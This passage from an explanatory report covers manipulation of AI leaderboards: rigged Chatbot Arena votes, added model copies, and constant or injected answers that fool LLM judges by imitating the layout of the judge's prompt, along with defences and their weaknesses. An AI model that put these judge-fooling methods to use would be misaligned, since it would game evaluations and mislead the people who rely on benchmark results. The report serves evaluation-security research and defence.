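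Adding copies of one model can raise another's rank because rank depends partly on which other models are on the list, a weakness that Bradley-Terry shares with the Borda count. If the model being promoted usually beats one that its rivals struggle against, ten copies of that weaker opponent give it many more easy wins. In a simulation, one model rose from 19th place to 4th this way, assuming that each copy would get the same results as the original.

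The 45-place gain involved no dishonest votes. It was the most favourable case, and close to the largest move possible on a list of 55. Dishonest votes alone moved many more models by over ten places. The easiest models to move had a cluster of slightly higher-scoring rivals just above them, as most models on Arena's list do. Gains of two or three places took under 2% of the votes, or about 2,000.

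### How many votes an attack needs

Two studies from January 2025 had already estimated what vote rigging would require, both using about 1.7 million real Arena votes. For one of them, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google, Berkeley and elsewhere worked with Arena's developers. Their simulated attacker voted only when it recognised the model it favoured in a battle.

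| Model and change in rank | Dishonest votes | Battles the attacker had to open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker who votes only in battles that include the favoured model can't use most battles, because that model rarely appears. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the attacker votes in every battle. With 20,000 votes, this raised a model by about 10 places, compared with 4 when the attacker intervened only in the model's own battles. The model still rose at least five places when it appeared in none of the new battles. The average gain was three to five places in a more realistic test, where the attacker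 had to guess which of 25 models had written each answer while other people were also voting. Oyarhoseini and colleagues later found a way to choose votes so that fewer were needed.

Manipulating a larger leaderboard takes proportionally more votes. When Fleisig and colleagues varied the total number of votes from a quarter of the original to double it, manipulating the same percentage gave much the same gain. Arena's text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, so 2% would be about 185,000 votes. Its code and search leaderboards have far fewer votes and are easier to manipulate.

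The scores of new models on the text leaderboard are also easier to change, because these models have few votes. By the Bradley-Terry formula, about 130 false wins against evenly matched opponents would have raised Gemini 4 Carbon by 10 points in mid-November, when it had 4,273 votes. Claude Opus 4.6, with 84,375 votes, would have needed about 2,500 for the same gain. Muse Wonder, in third place, could have matched Carbon's score with about 600 false wins. These figures assume that Arena would have counted every false vote.

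### Arena's defences

The Google and Berkeley researchers told Arena about the weakness in August 2024. The site already had bot protection from Cloudflare, limits on how fast people could vote, and a system for detecting malicious users. It also discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. By January 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from bots.

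Without any defences, the attack would have cost about $440, almost all of it for training software to recognise the models. Requiring logins makes the attack more expensive because the attacker needs many accounts, but it may also change who uses the site and what they ask. Rejecting previously used prompts could make the attack much more expensive, because the attacker would have to train new recognition software for each new prompt, at about $2.20 each. If every battle needed its own prompt, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to fourth would have cost almost $40,000.

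Detecting dishonest voters is difficult because people have different tastes. The 2025 study tested whether a user's votes differed from the usual pattern. This caught attackers who voted at random in battles without their favourite model, but not those who followed the public ranking in those battles. Arena could catch the second group too by publishing slightly altered scores and looking for people whose votes match the alterations, but this would make the public leaderboard less accurate.

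Min and colleagues tried suspending users who kept casting the same kind of vote, which removed 80% of the gain from a simple attack. Their subtler attacks often escaped detection. They also tried discarding votes for models that were unlikely to win based on current scores. Even the strictest filter they tested only reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven, and such a filter also discards honest votes for unlikely winners.

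Fleisig and colleagues propose giving less weight to wins by weak models. The best version cut the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to 8, but slightly raised the average gain, from 2.74 places to 2.81. It also reversed the order of about 3% of model pairs when nobody was cheating. They also suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, to counter attackers who choose their prompts. This needs care because a few dozen votes in Scots could then matter as much as thousands in English, and an attacker would need fewer prompts to control the smaller group.

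Arena requires models to come from their original developers. This offers some protection against added copies, but a company could still enter several similar models of its own.

### What the simulations leave out

For ethical reasons, none of these studies cast dishonest votes on the live site, so they can't show how many false votes would get past Arena's defences or how quickly Arena would notice an attack. In January 2025 Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that there had been none, because a careful attack would look much like ordinary voting.

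The main results in "Leaderboard Hacking" also assume that voters can identify the models. When Fleisig and colleagues tested this on Arena's released answers, they identified most open-weight models with over 80% precision and OpenAI's models with about 40–50%, compared with 25% for guessing. The Google and Berkeley researchers exceeded 95% accuracy for most models by choosing the prompts themselves. For each of three models, Min and colleagues correctly identified 22 to 30 of every 30 answers from the real site. Anonymity evidently doesn't stop a determined attacker, although recognising a few models is easier than recognising the hundreds on today's list.

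Outsiders also know little about the current defences. Arena's policy of April 2026 describes how the site samples models and weights votes, but mentions no measures against fraud. According to Arena's FAQ, visitors can submit as many votes as they like. Keeping the details of fraud detection secret is sensible, since attackers could use them. Arena could still publish how many votes it rejects, which would give readers some idea of the scale of the problem.

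### Constant answers that fooled GPT-4

A model can cheat an automated judge without giving any useful answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that answered every prompt with the same text, which contained no information useful to a user. With a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the null model scored higher than the best verified model on all three benchmarks they tested.

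| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 out of 10 | 8.96 out of 10 |

Flattery and confident claims of quality didn't work, and constant answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so that the judge misidentified the text it was supposed to grade. A handwritten version scored 76.8%, and an automated search for a better opening raised that to 86.5%.

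The benchmarks' usual safeguards did little to stop this. Arena-Hard-Auto's judge writes its own answer first and sees the two models' answers in both orders, but still preferred the constant text. AlpacaEval's length correction raised the text's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the text was short. Secret test prompts wouldn't have helped either, since the researchers developed the text on a different set of questions.

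The first defence tested was to keep the judge's real instructions private and publish only reworded versions. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, text developed using the reworded versions still had a win rate of 92.1% under the real instructions with the length correction, and 80.2% without it. The second defence was a filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and it did not flag the handwritten version.

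### Tests of newer judges

Judges released since then have had similar problems. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that decide whether an answer is correct. GPT-4o accepted answers that were only punctuation up to 35% of the time, and Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 also accepted some near-empty answers. Judges that the researchers had trained to reject such answers accepted almost none. These tests had right and wrong answers, so the rates don't apply directly to judges of preference.

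*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences on 13 judge models. The judges were vulnerable when they graded single answers and when they compared two. No single defence was best at all three of stopping attacks, preserving normal accuracy and keeping costs low. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the wording of the judge's instructions alone could change resistance to attack by up to 40 percentage points. The survey names two defences as the most effective. One changes how the software splits an answer into tokens, which makes the judge worse at grading ordinary answers. The other uses a language model to look for attacks, which is expensive.

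An answer can also mislead a judge without any unusual formatting. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that can assess images as well as text. Adding a plausible explanation to wrong answers made 12 of the judges more inclined to accept them, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. A filter for strange text would not catch this, and people may well be misled too.

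Current judges do much better on answers that are simply bad. *HandsOnAid* (2026), a study of a first-aid assistant, mixed 45 control answers in with the real ones. Some controls sounded clear but gave no help, and six contained a dangerous instruction. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 all scored every control in the correct range and caught all six dangers. This is encouraging, but the judges had a reference answer and a rubric, and nobody had designed the controls to confuse them. In 2024, GPT-4 also rejected empty self-praise but was then fooled by the constant text. None of these later studies tried that text on judges as recent as Claude Opus 5, so it is unclear whether those judges would resist it.

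### Whether WildBench's checklists help

None of the attacks above targeted WildBench. Its checklists give the judge specific questions to consider, which should make a crude constant answer less likely to succeed. For the G20 essay, for instance, the judge would have to decide whether the text discusses young people and ancient India. The first-aid test gives this some support, because its judges had a rubric and scored clear-sounding but unhelpful answers below the reference answers. But those judges could also read the reference answers, and WildBench doesn't give its judge any reference answers.

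Lin and colleagues introduced the checklists to make grading less ambiguous, not to stop cheating. The judge reads the checklist and the answer in the same prompt, so an answer that makes it misread the prompt's layout could also make it misapply the checklist. Grading one answer at a time, as WB-Score does, doesn't prevent this by itself, since the constant text scored 9.55 on MT-Bench, which also grades answers singly. The checklists probably help against lazy cheating, but evaluators shouldn't rely on them against a deliberate attack until they have been tested directly. Reading a small sample of answers would expose a null model immediately.

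### Attacks on voters and judges compared

Different people can manipulate each kind of test, and the damage is easier to find and repair in one than in the other.

| Attack | Who could do it | What might reveal it | How to repair the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest votes | Anyone who can recognise the models | Unusual voting patterns | Delete the votes and recalculate the scores |
| Chosen prompts | Any organised group of visitors | A surge of similar prompts | Give those prompts less weight |
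| Added copies | A company that can list models | Near-identical models on the public list | Remove the copies and recalculate |
| Answers that mislead a judge | Whoever supplies the answers | Strange text in the saved answers | Disqualify or regrade the answers |

Developers have the strongest motive for any of these attacks and are best placed to rig votes for their own models. A company that runs its own model can recognise the model's answers by checking its records, so it doesn't need to train software to identify them. Outsiders, such as fans of one company or people who want to harm another, can also attack Arena. On an automated benchmark, they usually can't change what a model writes.

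Misleading a judge model is probably cheaper than rigging Arena's votes. The search for the constant text used against AlpacaEval ran for 384 rounds on ten practice questions, which took at least 3,840 verdicts. That is about as many as five ordinary runs of the benchmark, and would have cost around $50 in total at 2024 prices. The attacker also needs no accounts and can test the text privately until it works. Rigging Arena takes hundreds or thousands of votes on a live site, and each vote gives Arena another chance to notice.

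A null model is easy to spot, but a more careful cheater could add the misleading text to real answers. Zheng, Pang and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 answers and reached win rates above 90% with Llama 3 judges. The evaluator still has all the text the judge read, so it can search the saved answers, remove the suspicious text and grade them again for a few dollars. Arena can also recalculate its scores quickly, but it must first work out which votes to delete, and a single dishonest vote looks the same as an honest one from someone with unusual taste.
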